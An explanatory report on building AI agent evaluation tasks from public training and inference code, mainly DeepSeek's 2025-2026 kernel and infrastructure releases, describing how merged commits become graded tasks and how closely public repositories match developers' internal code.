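# Frontier AI developers' open-source training and inference code as a source of evaluation tasks

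## Why public code stands in for confidential work, and how a commit becomes a task

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, write large amounts of software to train those models and run them for users. Most of that software is confidential, but some developers have published parts of theirs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released pieces of its infrastructure in 2025 and 2026. NVIDIA publishes the training library Megatron-LM, Meta publishes torchtitan, and Google publishes MaxText. Evaluators use this public code to test AI agents, which are models that edit files and run commands over many steps. An engineer's past change to a real training system comes with a known solution and often tests, so an evaluator can undo the change, ask an agent to make it again, and check the result.

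These evaluators want to know how much of the engineering inside a frontier developer an agent could do. The answer bears on how fast AI research might move once models carry out much of it, and on whether people could still follow and correct the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) addresses both concerns and proposes fourteen metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. One is performance on evaluations of AI research and engineering, and the paper lists several weaknesses in this metric. Benchmarks leave out much of the ambiguity, long time horizons and coordination across projects that real research involves. Tasks drawn from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, may also have been in the models' training data, in which case the scores overstate ability.

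Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) present a template in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* for the reports on internal AI use that developers prepare under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. They recommend that developers include, among other evidence, a more direct measurement: the fraction of software engineering tasks that a model can solve in the company's "actual development codebase". They argue that a public benchmark may not capture how capable a model is within the particular code and infrastructure it can access. The legal frameworks leave developers wide discretion over what to include, so the figure remains a recommendation.

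It is also hard to define, as Delaney and colleagues admit, because someone has to decide how to count and weight the tasks, and how much human review a result can receive and still count as the model's own. If a model completes nine one-hour fixes but fails at one redesign that would take an engineer sixty hours, it has completed 90% of the tasks but only 13% of the work, measured in engineer hours.

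OpenAI has measured something close to this on its own code. To evaluate GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI took changes its employees had made, reset the repository to its state before each change, gave an agent a written description of the change and graded the result with a hidden test. The system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (the document on capabilities and safety that accompanies the model) describes a similar evaluation, Monorepo-Bench, on a large internal repository. OpenAI still used Monorepo-Bench for GPT-5.5 but had dropped it by the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 because it was "becoming saturated", meaning that the models' scores were nearing the maximum.

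Agents could not yet do the whole job. One of the evaluations OpenAI now uses instead consists of 41 real bugs from its internal research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also gives figures from live use, based on an automated classifier that judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The rates also exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier found uncertain. Counting assisted successes or uncertain outcomes differently would change the solve rate, which is the difficulty that Delaney and colleagues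 foresaw.

Outsiders cannot inspect tasks drawn from a company's confidential code, run another company's model on them or judge whether the selection was fair. They can do all of this with tasks drawn from public code, but they then need to establish how closely that code resembles the confidential code.

### The engineering terms

A training framework is software that runs a training job across many accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). It feeds in the data, computes how each of the model's parameters should change, synchronizes the chips and saves the model's state so the job can restart after a failure. An inference engine loads the finished model and uses it to answer requests, grouping those of many users to keep the chips busy. Both depend on kernels, which are small programs that each perform one operation on an accelerator, such as a matrix multiplication. An engineer can often speed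 up a kernel without changing the rest of the system, but a new feature in a training framework may require edits in dozens of files.

Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, process each token (a word or part of one). A small component called the router chooses which experts to use, for instance 8 out of 256. The model can therefore have many parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token.

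Large models do not fit in the memory of one chip, and a single chip would be far too slow to train them, so engineers divide the work. Data parallelism gives each chip or group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. The copies then average their gradients, which indicate how to change the parameters. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer, so several chips each compute part of one multiplication and then combine the results. Pipeline parallelism puts consecutive layers on different chips, and each chip passes its output to the next. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips, so tokens must travel to the chip that holds their expert and back.

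Engineers combine these methods. A job with 8-way tensor, 4-way pipeline and 16-way data parallelism uses 512 chips. This matters for evaluation because some mistakes appear only when code runs on several chips. If a programmer sums the gradients of eight copies where the method calls for an average, the result is eight times too large. On one chip the sum and the average are the same, so a one-chip test will pass.

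### From a merged change to a graded task

A repository holds a project's files and its history, which is a sequence of commits. Each commit records a set of edits, along with an author, a date and a message. On GitHub, engineers usually submit their edits as a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes with a description, discussion, tests and a decision on whether to merge.

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, turned such records into tasks on a large scale. Each problem pairs a resolved issue (a bug report or request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the pull request that settled it, according to OpenAI's post on why it no longer uses a later version of the benchmark. *InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training and inference software, including Megatron-LM.

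An invented example shows how a commit becomes a task. A training framework has a mixture-of-experts layer that sends each token to one expert, and every expert has room for the same fixed number of tokens. The function `expert_capacity(tokens, experts)` computes that number by dividing tokens by experts and rounding down. With 100 tokens and 8 experts it returns 12, so the layer has room for only 96 tokens and drops at least four, however evenly the router spreads them. An engineer opens a pull request that rounds up instead. The function now returns 13, which makes room for 104 tokens, so all 100 fit if they are spread evenly. She adds two tests, a colleague approves the change, and they merge it. A benchmark builder then turns the change into a task as follows.

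1. The builder copies the repository as it stood just before the merge. This is the pre-change snapshot, from which the agent starts, and in it the function still rounds down. The builder also strips out all later history, since an agent could otherwise look up the answer.
2. The builder writes a task description: "The layer drops tokens even when routing is balanced. Make `expert_capacity` return the smallest number of places per expert that holds all tokens under balanced routing."
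3. The engineer's own edit becomes the reference patch, the known correct solution. The agent never sees it. It gives the builder a way to prove that the task is solvable on the benchmark's machines.
4. The tests that came with the change become the official tests. One checks that 100 tokens and 8 experts give 13; it fails on the snapshot and passes with the reference patch. The other checks that 96 tokens and 8 experts give 12, and it passes in both states. Its purpose is to catch an agent that breaks what already worked.
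5. When the agent has finished, the builder applies its patch to a fresh copy of the snapshot, puts the official tests back in case the agent altered them, and runs them.

An agent that adds one to the old result gets 13 in both tests. That passes the first test, but the answer to the second is 12, so the agent fails the task. An agent that rounds up passes both tests.

The resolved rate is the share of tasks on which an agent's patch passes every test that the reference patch, the engineer's own solution, passes. If one of a pull request's six tests needs more GPUs than the builder has, the reference patch will fail it too, so the agent only has to pass the other five. Tasks earn no partial credit, so solving 9 of 20 gives a resolved rate of 45%, no matter how many tests the agent failed on the other 11.

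The description and the tests need particular care because they may not match. The tests may check less than the description asks for. Suppose the layer contains a second copy of the old formula and uses it when reserving memory. An agent that corrects only `expert_capacity` will pass both official tests, but the layer will still drop tokens. The tests may also depend on something the description leaves out. If the engineer had moved the corrected formula into a new function called `slots_per_expert`, her tests would call it by that name, and an agent that fixed the arithmetic under any other name would fail. SWE-bench gives the agent the original issue text, whose author was reporting a problem and had no reason to specify an interface. For its internal tasks, OpenAI has people write the prompts and the tests.

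The procedure requires at least a working version of the code from before the change, an edit with a recognisable purpose, some statement of that purpose, and tests. A builder can write missing tests afterwards, though this takes work and the tests may check the wrong thing. The earlier version is much harder to recover if the developer did not publish it.

### Three kinds of public repository

How much of this material is public depends on how the developer released the code. A snapshot release is code written in private and published in one or a few large commits, without its internal history. A mirrored repository is a public repository that repeatedly receives copies of changes made and reviewed in a private one. In a public-first repository, the developer's engineers write, review and test their changes in public.

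The three kinds of repository would record the rounding fix differently. In a snapshot release, it would be part of a first commit of perhaps 40,000 lines. The directory would be empty before that commit, so the only change an agent could reproduce would be the whole library. A mirrored repository might show the fix as its own commit, with its tests but without the discussion, or combine it with eleven unrelated edits in a nightly commit. A public-first repository would hold the pull request, the reviewer's comments and the test results.

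An outsider can usually work out which kind a repository is. The table gives the typical appearance of each.

| Sign | Snapshot release | Mirrored repository | Public-first repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commit | Nearly the whole program, with little after it | Often nearly the whole program, followed by regular commits | Often small, unless the project began in private |
| Authors and messages | One person or a company account, with brief messages | A bot account, or messages ending in a machine-written line | Named engineers, with links to pull requests |
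| Review and automated tests | None in public | In private, before copying; some tests may run again in public | In public, before the merge |
| References to missing internal modules | Possible, where the editing was incomplete | Common | Rare |
| Delay after internal use | Weeks to years | Usually hours or days | Little or none |

None of these signs is conclusive alone. A large first commit shows only that the code was first developed in private; later commits show whether development then moved into the open. Automatic trailers are better evidence. These are lines that a program adds at the end of a commit message, such as `Origin-Revision: 48213`, to record the number of the matching change in the private repository. Copybara, Google's tool for copying code between repositories, can add them. A bot's name in the author field is weaker evidence, because public-first projects also use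 bots to update dependencies or merge changes that people have approved.

The activity between a pull request's opening and its merge shows whether the change was reviewed in public. If reviewers asked for corrections and the author made them, the work took place in public. If the author opened and merged a 2,000-line pull request within three minutes, without a comment, it was reviewed elsewhere or not at all. Automated tests leave similar evidence, since most projects run them on every proposed change. A public log of failures and later successes shows the engineer at work. If there is only a link to an address inside the company's network, the tests ran in private.

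If a file imports a package called `internal_storage` that isn't in the repository, the developer's own version has a part that the public version lacks, and the package's name suggests what that part does. Comments that cite a private bug tracker are also left over from the internal version. Careful developers remove all of these traces before publication, so a repository without them could be complete or thoroughly edited.

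The delay between internal use and publication is the hardest sign to determine from the repository alone. Commit dates are ordinary text fields, and a program that copies commits can fill in either the date of the original change or the date of the copy. Outside sources provide firmer evidence. For example, a technical report might describe a model trained in January using a technique whose code appeared in the repository in June.

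A repository can also change kind over time. A company may begin with a snapshot, mirror its private work for some years, and then have its engineers work directly on GitHub. A single project can also mix kinds, with one directory a mirror and another open to public contributions. In these cases, the label applies only to a particular period or part of the repository.

### Whether the code matches, and whether the history divides

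A repository's value as evaluation material depends on whether the public code matches what the developer runs and whether the history records the work in pieces that an evaluator can grade. A repository with the company's name on it and thousands of commits can seem to meet both conditions when it meets only one.

Suppose one developer publishes the kernel that serves its main model, exactly as it runs in its data centres, in a single commit of 6,000 lines. An evaluator can read how the kernel works but has no record of the twenty attempts and corrections that led to it. She can still build a task by deleting part of the kernel and asking an agent to restore it, but she has to decide where each task begins and ends, because the commit history doesn't show how the engineers divided the work. Suppose a second developer maintains a training library with 3,000 reviewed pull requests, most of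 them with tests, but trains its flagship model with a different, private framework. That history would yield hundreds of tasks, all about software that the flagship model does not depend on.

A score on the second developer's library still has some value. Splitting a matrix across eight chips poses much the same problems in any framework, so an agent that repeatedly fails at it in public code is unlikely to manage it in private code. Success in public code is weaker evidence, because the agent cannot have seen the private framework's conventions and internal services in training but may well have read the public library, including the changes it is supposed to reproduce. Builders can reduce that advantage by using only changes merged after a model's training data ends, but this excludes most of the library's history.

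Public code matches a company's internal code to varying degrees. It may be the same files that run in production, an edited or earlier version of them, or a separate program that solves the same problem. The match may also depend on the purpose, as when a company's researchers use a library for experiments and its production team uses something else.

Anyone with a copy of a repository can study how its commits might become tasks by counting the pull requests, seeing how many included tests, and trying to run the code as it was before each merge. Only the developer knows how closely the public code matches what it runs internally. Outsiders have to rely on its technical reports, announcements and documentation, and on the occasional import of a module that is missing from the public repository.

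## What DeepSeek released in February 2025 and what it kept back

In the last week of February 2025, DeepSeek published part of the software behind its two best-known models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model released in December 2024, and R1 is a reasoning model built on V3 and released a month later. TechNode reported that DeepSeek had promised on 21 February to publish five repositories over the coming week. DeepSeek (2025) called them "humble building blocks of our online service: documented, deployed, and battle-tested in production". It had published eight by 28 February, since it released more than one on two of the days, and on 1 March it added a description of the system that served both models.

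DeepSeek took most of its measurements on NVIDIA's H800, the version of the H100 GPU that NVIDIA sold in China. H800s exchange data more slowly than H100s, which helps explain why so much of the code deals with communication between chips.

### FlashMLA (24 February)

FlashMLA is a kernel for attention, the step in which a model relates the token it is processing to earlier tokens. An inference engine stores two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value, in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with every token, and a GPU can spend more time reading it than doing arithmetic on it. DeepSeek's models therefore use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses a token's keys and values into one much shorter vector. FlashMLA works on this compressed cache during decoding, when the model writes its answer one token at a time. Decoding follows prefilling,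 when the model reads the whole prompt at once.

Conversations differ in length, so FlashMLA reads the cache in blocks of 64 tokens that can lie anywhere in the GPU's memory. A conversation of 1,000 tokens takes up 16 blocks, with 24 places left empty. Without blocks, the engine might have to reserve enough space for the longest conversation it could receive. DeepSeek reported that the kernel reaches 3,000 GB/s on the H800 when memory speed is the limit and 580 TFLOPS (trillion floating-point operations per second) when arithmetic is the limit.

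### DeepEP (25 February)

DeepEP moves tokens between GPUs in expert parallelism. Every mixture-of-experts layer has two transfer steps. In the first, called dispatch, the GPU holding a token sends it to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts. In the second, called combine, those GPUs send back the experts' results, and the original GPU adds them together, weighted by the router's scores.

Each of DeepSeek's machines, or nodes, contains eight GPUs. Data travels within a node over NVLink at up to about 160 GB/s. Between nodes it travels over a slower InfiniBand network, at up to about 50 GB/s, using RDMA, which lets one machine write directly into another's memory. If a token's eight experts sit in four other nodes, on two GPUs in each, a simple program would send eight copies of the token over InfiniBand. DeepEP sends one copy to each node, where the receiving GPU forwards it over NVLink,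 so only four copies cross the slower network. V3's router limits how many nodes a token must reach by choosing its experts from at most four groups.

The code in DeepSeek's *DeepEP* (2025) carries out the round trip as follows.

1. Each GPU counts how many of its tokens must go to every other GPU and every expert.
2. The GPUs exchange these counts, because a receiver cannot know in advance how many tokens will arrive. The receiver's CPU waits for the count before the program continues.
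3. The tokens travel in FP8, a format that uses one byte per number. Dispatch also returns a record of the route that each token took.
4. The experts process the tokens.
5. Combine uses the record to send the results back, now in BF16, which uses two bytes per number, and adds them up.

Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. In this pass, the gradients of a dispatch return through a combine, and those of a combine go out through a dispatch.

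DeepEP has one set of kernels for training and prefilling, where thousands of tokens move at once and bandwidth matters most. On release day, DeepSeek reported 153 to 158 GB/s within a node and 43 to 47 GB/s across 16 to 64 GPUs, close to the limits of the links. A second set is for decoding, where each GPU handles perhaps 128 tokens at a time and delay matters more than bandwidth. These kernels send everything directly by RDMA, without forwarding. Dispatch took 163 microseconds among 8 GPUs and 194 among 256, while combine took 318 and 360 respectively.

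The 8-GPU times follow from the amount of data sent and the measured bandwidth. A V3 token is a vector of 7,168 numbers, so sending 128 tokens to eight experts each in FP8 moves 7.3 million bytes. At 46 GB/s, this takes 160 microseconds. Combine takes about twice as long because each number uses twice as many bytes.

The decoding kernels can also hide this delay. The program starts a transfer and gets back a function, the hook, which it calls only when it needs the data. Meanwhile, the network cards move the data and the GPU uses all its processors to work on another part of the batch. The training kernels, however, occupy some of these processors. DeepSeek's example reserves 24 of the H800's 132 for them.

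Other engineers took up the design. Finn, in *Anatomy of a high-performance EP kernel*, credits DeepEP with setting the modern form of such kernels.

### DeepGEMM (26 February)

Most of the arithmetic in a large model is general matrix multiplication (GEMM). DeepGEMM does it in FP8, a number format that takes half the memory of BF16 but is much less precise. To limit the loss, DeepGEMM gives each small block of numbers its own scale factor, so a very large value reduces precision only within its own block. The GPU's matrix-multiplication units, called tensor cores, also lose precision when they add up long series of FP8 products, so DeepGEMM passes partial sums to the GPU's general-purpose cores, which add them more accurately.

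The library compiles each kernel when a program first needs it, for the exact matrix sizes involved, so it can adjust how it divides the work among the H800's 132 processors. For example, conventional tiles of 128 by 128 divide a result matrix of 256 by 7,168 into 112 pieces, which leaves 20 processors idle. Tiles of 128 by 112 divide it into 128 pieces and leave four idle.

The core kernel of DeepSeek's *DeepGEMM* (2025) is about 300 lines long. As of 5 March, the library's highest speed was 1,358 TFLOPS. In DeepSeek's comparison on ordinary matrices with 64 rows, it was 1.4 to 2.7 times as fast as the company's earlier code, which used CUTLASS, NVIDIA's toolkit for writing such kernels. With 4,096 rows, it was only 1.0 to 1.2 times as fast.

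### DualPipe and EPLB (27 February)

DualPipe is a schedule for pipeline parallelism, which splits each batch into micro-batches and sends them through a series of GPUs one after another. The last GPU is idle until the first micro-batch reaches it, and the first GPU is later idle until gradients come back. Engineers call this idle time the bubble.

DualPipe feeds micro-batches in from both ends of the pipeline. With eight GPUs, the first holds both the first and the last group of layers, and so does the eighth. In the middle of a training step, each GPU therefore has a forward pass for a micro-batch travelling one way and a backward pass for a micro-batch travelling the other way. Neither pass depends on the other, so the GPU can compute part of the backward pass while the forward micro-batch's tokens travel to their experts, then return to the forward pass when the backward pass has to communicate.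 If each pass needs 6 milliseconds of computation and 4 of communication, the two take 20 milliseconds in sequence but could take as little as 12 with perfect overlap.

The table gives the formulas from DeepSeek's *DualPipe* (2025), which compares the DualPipe schedule with two others, 1F1B and ZB1P. In 1F1B, each GPU alternates forward and backward passes. ZB1P also postpones part of the backward pass to fill time when the GPU would otherwise be idle. P is the number of pipeline stages, F the time for a forward pass, B the time for a full backward pass, W the part of B that computes weight gradients, and F&B the time for an overlapped pair of forward and backward passes. The example, which is not DeepSeek's, uses P = 8, F = 1, B = 2, W = 1 and F&B = 3.

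| Schedule | Bubble | Example | Copies of parameters | Memory for intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (P − 1)(F + B) | 21 | 1 | P |
| ZB1P | (P − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 7 | 1 | P |
| DualPipe | (P/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 6 | 2 | P + 1 |

With these values, DualPipe's bubble is only slightly smaller than ZB1P's. DualPipe's main advantage is that it hides communication throughout the step, but it requires a second copy of the parameters.

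On the day of the release, Qi, Wan and colleagues (2025) at Sea AI Lab pointed out in *DualPipe could be better without the Dual* that the second copy of the model's parameters is unnecessary. In an eight-GPU DualPipe, the first and eighth GPUs hold the same layers, as do the second and seventh, and so on, so half of the GPUs can be removed. A micro-batch then runs down the remaining four GPUs through the first half of the model and back up through the second half, tracing a V. Qi and colleagues say this barely changes the schedule's other properties. DeepSeek's repository later gained an example of a schedule called DualPipeV, which SourcePulse's *DualPipe by deepseek-ai* lists beside the original.

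Two smaller repositories came out on the same day. EPLB, the expert-parallel load balancer, computes which busy experts to copy and where to put the copies, since routers rarely spread tokens evenly. In Finn's illustration, four of sixteen experts receive no tokens in one step. The other repository holds recordings of GPU activity that show how computation and communication overlap. The training recording uses V3's pretraining settings, with experts spread over 64 GPUs, but DeepSeek left out the communication between pipeline stages for simplicity, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 4*.

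### 3FS (28 February)

The Fire-Flyer File System, or 3FS, combines the solid-state drives of many machines into one store that every GPU node can read quickly. Training jobs use it to load examples in random order and to save checkpoints, or copies of the model's state. The inference service uses it to keep KV caches on disk, which costs less than keeping them in memory. 3FS stores several copies of the data and passes each write from one to the next in a fixed order. The protocol lets a client read from any copy without getting outdated data.

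DeepSeek tested the read speed of its Fire-Flyer File System (3FS) on 180 storage nodes, with more than 500 other machines requesting data. The project's README reports a total of about 6.6 TiB/s, roughly four fifths of what the storage nodes' network cards could carry. DeepSeek released 3FS with smallpond, a data-processing framework. In a test with 25 storage nodes and 50 compute nodes, smallpond sorted 110.5 TiB in 30 minutes and 14 seconds.

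### Testing the production claim

Only DeepSeek can confirm that it ran this code in production, and most of the evidence comes from DeepSeek itself, but the details in its READMEs fit the claim and would be odd to invent. DeepSeek turned off congestion control in DeepEP because it had "not observed significant congestion in our production environment". It tuned the library's default settings on its internal cluster and measured the decoding kernels at what it called a typical production setting. The 3FS read test ran while training jobs were using the same cluster. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Fire-Flyer File System from DeepSeek* (2025) pointed to an earlier description of the design and wrote that the company had used 3FS for several years.

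The claim fits DualPipe less well than some other releases, because DualPipe is a training schedule and so cannot literally be a building block of an online service. The public version also lacks a central piece, the `overlapped_forward_backward` function, which interleaves the forward and backward passes for a particular model's layers. Programmers have to write this function themselves to use DualPipe on a real model. DeepSeek published the order in which the passes run, but not the function it used for V3. The recordings of GPU activity show the result of the interleaving but do not include the code.

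DeepSeek announced DeepGEMM as "powering V3/R1 training and inference", yet it measured the library's speed against another internal implementation. DeepSeek therefore had at least two ways to do the same multiplication, and it gave no date for any switch from one to the other. It may have used DeepGEMM to serve users in February 2025 without having used it to train V3 in 2024. All the matrix sizes in the speed tests come from inference, so the claim about training has less support.

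DeepGEMM also covers only the multiplication. Its inputs must already be in FP8 and in a particular memory layout, and DeepSeek advised users to build the conversion into the kernels that run beforehand. DeepSeek included simple conversion functions in the library but warned that they may be slow. It presumably had fast versions of its own, since slow conversions would cancel much of the gain from a fast multiplication.

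DeepSeek warned that DeepEP's code "may have some slight differences" from the V3 paper. The warning covers only differences from the paper, so the library may or may not match the version on DeepSeek's servers. DeepEP also needed a modified copy of NVSHMEM, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. DeepSeek published the modification, so outsiders could rebuild that copy.

### The inference system

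On 1 March, DeepSeek published an overview of the system that served V3 and R1, Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reported. The system used expert parallelism, which spreads a model's experts across GPUs, over many nodes. When each GPU holds only a few experts, it can process those experts' tokens from many users together, which makes the matrix multiplications more efficient. The system also overlapped computation with communication and balanced the load between GPUs.

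DeepSeek reported that an eight-GPU H800 node handled on average 73,700 input tokens per second during prefilling or 14,800 output tokens per second during decoding. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the overview's totals for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, which were 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens. At the stated rates, the input would keep 95.5 nodes busy for the whole day and the output 131.4, for a total of 226.9. This is almost exactly the average of 226.75 nodes that DeepSeek reported, so the two rates describe separate groups of nodes, one for prefilling and one for decoding. DeepSeek probably calculated the rates from the totals, so the match does not independently confirm the rates.

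The input rate also counts 342 billion tokens, 56% of the input, that the GPUs did not have to process because the system had seen the same text before and stored the results in its KV cache on disk. Excluding those tokens, each prefilling node processed about 32,000 tokens per second, which is the appropriate figure to compare with a run of the public kernels on fresh prompts.

Most of the techniques in the overview have a counterpart in the released code. DeepEP carries tokens between nodes, DeepGEMM multiplies the experts' matrices, FlashMLA handles attention during decoding, EPLB plans where the experts go, and 3FS can hold the cache. DeepSeek also documented that DeepGEMM can take the output of DeepEP's decoding kernels as its input.

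The releases do not include the program that combines these parts into a service. That program accepts requests, groups them into batches, checks the cache for earlier text and chooses a node for each job. It also has to handle changing demand, since DeepSeek's service grew to 278 nodes at its peak. DeepSeek released only part of what is needed to overlap computation with communication. DeepEP's hook lets a GPU compute during a transfer, but DeepSeek leaves users to choose which computation to run then, because attention, dispatch, expert computation and combine can take different amounts of time. Throughput per node depends on all these decisions as well as on the kernels.

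### The engine DeepSeek kept private

DeepSeek kept back its inference engine, and in April 2025 it explained why it would not publish it. Its statement, *The Path to Open-Sourcing the DeepSeek Inference Engine*, describes the engine as an early fork (a separately developed copy) of vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine. DeepSeek had made the fork more than a year earlier.

DeepSeek gave three reasons for keeping back its inference engine. First, it had customised the engine so heavily for its own models that other people would find it hard to extend, although its structure still resembled vLLM's. Second, the engine depended on DeepSeek's internal infrastructure, including its cluster management tools, and could not run elsewhere without substantial changes. Third, DeepSeek described itself as a small research team focused on better models, without the capacity to maintain a large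 public project. It decided instead to contribute improvements to existing open-source projects, working with their developers, and to extract reusable parts of the engine as separate libraries.

The February components can therefore be authentic even though the system that joins them remains private. A kernel is comparatively easy to extract because it just takes in numbers and returns numbers, and depends little on the surrounding program. A scheduler, however, has to track how many machines are free, which have failed and where each user's cache is stored, so it depends on the infrastructure that DeepSeek wanted to keep out of the release.

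An evaluator can use the public code to test whether an agent can make DeepGEMM, which DeepSeek says it uses, run faster, but not whether the agent could find out why the whole service slows down when one node's network card starts to fail. DeepSeek's inference engine began as a fork of vLLM, and the many changes in vLLM's public history could supply tasks about scheduling and batching. Those tasks would not cover the changes DeepSeek made to its fork over a year or more.

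### The early commit histories

DeepSeek set up the public repositories only days before releasing them. The table gives the dates and sizes for three. The sizes include everything in each repository, even images, so they are only a rough upper limit on how much code the first commits contained.

| Repository | Created on GitHub | Released | Size of repository | Developers named in the README |
|---|---|---|---|---|
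| DeepGEMM | 13 February 2025 | 26 February 2025 | 560 KB on 5 March 2025 | 4 |
| DeepEP | 17 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 1.1 MB on 25 February 2025 | 9 |
| DualPipe | 26 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 86 KB on 27 February 2025 | 3 |

DualPipe shows the gap most clearly. DeepSeek had described the algorithm in its V3 technical report in December 2024, but the repository was only 13 hours old when DeepSeek made its release-day changes, so the development must have taken place elsewhere. The repository's creation date alone doesn't prove that the internal history is missing, since a developer can copy old commits into a new repository.

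The evidence for 3FS is more direct. An early copy of *Fire-Flyer File System* on GitHub contains the whole program, mostly in C++, with a history of two commits. If the Hacker News commenter was right about the system's age, those two commits hold several years of work. Another copy has 83 commits and a third has 110, though some of these may be the copiers' own. The copies are undated, so the counts show that the public history grew but not how quickly.

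The READMEs list the code's developers, but the release doesn't include the work that produced the code. DeepEP, DeepGEMM and DualPipe have ten developers between them, which fits DeepSeek's description of itself as a small team. Nine worked on DeepEP, including all four DeepGEMM developers and two of DualPipe's three. The third DualPipe developer is Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder.

The documentation records some of DeepSeek's trial and error. While writing DeepEP, the engineers tried a faster instruction for reading data that other GPUs were changing, but it sometimes returned outdated values. After studying NVIDIA's documentation, they guessed that an additional setting would prevent this. Their tests on Hopper GPUs supported the guess, although NVIDIA does not define how the instruction should behave when used this way. For DeepGEMM, they noticed that a newer version of NVIDIA's compiler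 made one kernel faster. They compared the machine code from the two versions, found a single bit that differed in a series of instructions, and wrote their own script to change similar bits. This improved performance by more than 10% in some cases. DeepSeek's internal commit history presumably contains many such episodes, including the failures, while the public record includes only those the engineers thought worth explaining.

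Outsiders began to contribute after the release. In a later version of the *DeepEP* README, DeepSeek credits Tencent's network department with a speedup of up to 30%, dated 22 April 2025. Another contribution, dated 5 June, made the decoding kernels use NVLink where they could. Among 8 GPUs, it cut dispatch time from 163 to 77 microseconds and combine time from 318 to 114. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and this change was number 173, so the repository had received at least 173 issues and pull requests within about 14 weeks.

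On 22 April DeepSeek released a new version of the FlashMLA kernel that reached 660 TFLOPS and ran compute-bound workloads 5% to 15% faster. The interface stayed the same, and DeepSeek published an article on how the new kernel worked. On 1 August the project announced that NVIDIA had contributed attention kernels for its next generation of GPUs.

The four projects began as snapshot releases, and their development then became partly public. They also stayed active. Good First Issue's *deepseek-ai repositories* dates DeepEP's latest commit to 26 May 2026 and DeepGEMM's to 1 June 2026, after DeepSeek had added DeepEP V2 and Mega MoE. Some of the later changes could become evaluation tasks, but many of the best-documented ones record how engineers at other companies, such as Tencent and NVIDIA, improved DeepSeek's code.

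They also require expensive equipment. In DeepSeek's tables, Tencent's optimisation raised dispatch speed from 44 to 58 GB/s on 32 GPUs and from 46 to 51 GB/s on 64, but speed on 16 GPUs stayed at 43 GB/s. To grade an agent's attempt at the same change, an evaluator would need at least four eight-GPU nodes connected by a fast network, because on two nodes a successful patch might look no faster than the original code.

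## DeepSeek's 2026 kernel releases as candidate tasks

In April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of DeepSeek-V4, two mixture-of-experts models that can take in a million tokens at once. It had already published much of the kernel code they needed. Pull request 304 in the DeepGEMM repository, which DeepSeek dates to 16 April, added Mega MoE, a kernel that runs a whole mixture-of-experts layer. It also added an FP4 version of the indexer, which picks the earlier text a model attends to. FP4 is a format that uses half a byte per number.

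The README for DeepEP V2, a rewrite of the communication library, has no date. Machine Heart's *DeepSeek Unveils Tile Kernels and DeepEP V2* reported that DeepEP V2 came out on the same day as a new library, TileKernels, and before DeepSeek-V4. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0*, the launch-day post from the developers of the open-source inference engine SGLang, is dated 25 April.

### TileKernels

*Tile Kernels* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a library written in TileLang, a language for describing GPU kernels in Python. The kernels handle work around the large matrix multiplications, such as choosing experts, converting numbers to FP8 or FP4, and mixing the outputs of successive layers.

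Most models add each layer's output to one running vector per token, but V4 keeps several such vectors and mixes them at every layer with a small matrix. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report, explains that training often became unstable when this matrix was unconstrained. DeepSeek now makes every row and column add up to 1 by dividing each column by its sum, then each row by its sum, and repeating this 20 times. After one round, a matrix with rows (1, 3) and (1, 1) becomes (0.40, 0.60) and (0.67, 0.33). Its columns, which added up to 2 and 4, now add up to 1.07 and 0.93.

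An agent's version of such a kernel is easy to grade. TileKernels includes plain PyTorch implementations for comparison, and its tests can check results alone or measure speed as well. None of the listed operations sends data between GPUs, so one Hopper or Blackwell GPU (the two most recent NVIDIA generations the library supports) should be enough. The commit history is less useful because an early copy of TileKernels on GitHub has only three commits, which leaves a task builder few earlier versions for an agent to start from.

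Wang and colleagues wrote that although DeepSeek had used some of the kernels internally, the kernels "do not represent best practices" and still needed better code and documentation. An evaluator who used this code as a reference solution should therefore expect some agents to beat it. A later README, *TileKernels*, with an entry for 30 September 2026, no longer contains the warning, and in it DeepSeek says it has used all the kernels in its own training and inference. By then DeepSeek had removed the transpose kernels and added others, so the two statements cover different sets of kernels.

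### DeepEP V2

DeepEP V2 has a single interface for large batches and decoding, and it replaces V1's modified NVSHMEM library with a component of NCCL, NVIDIA's standard library for communication between GPUs. In the README, DeepSeek claims up to 1.3 times V1's peak performance and up to a fourfold reduction in the GPU processors used for communication. Secondary reports match these claims. For training like V3's, the number of processors falls from 24 to between 4 and 6. An H800 has 132 processors, so using 6 for communication instead of 24 leaves 126 for computation instead of 108, or 17% more.

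DeepSeek provides no side-by-side test for the 1.3 figure. It reports that V2 on Hopper GPUs reaches a dispatch speed of 90 GB/s across two nodes and 61 GB/s across four. These speeds exceed the roughly 50 GB/s that each link carries because DeepSeek also counts data that stays local. If tokens spread evenly, half of the data stays local with two nodes and a quarter with four, so about 45 GB/s would cross the network in both cases. That is close to the link's limit, so an evaluator who timed communication alone could miss much of V2's benefit. To measure that benefit, she would also need to limit the number of processors or run a matrix multiplication at the same time.

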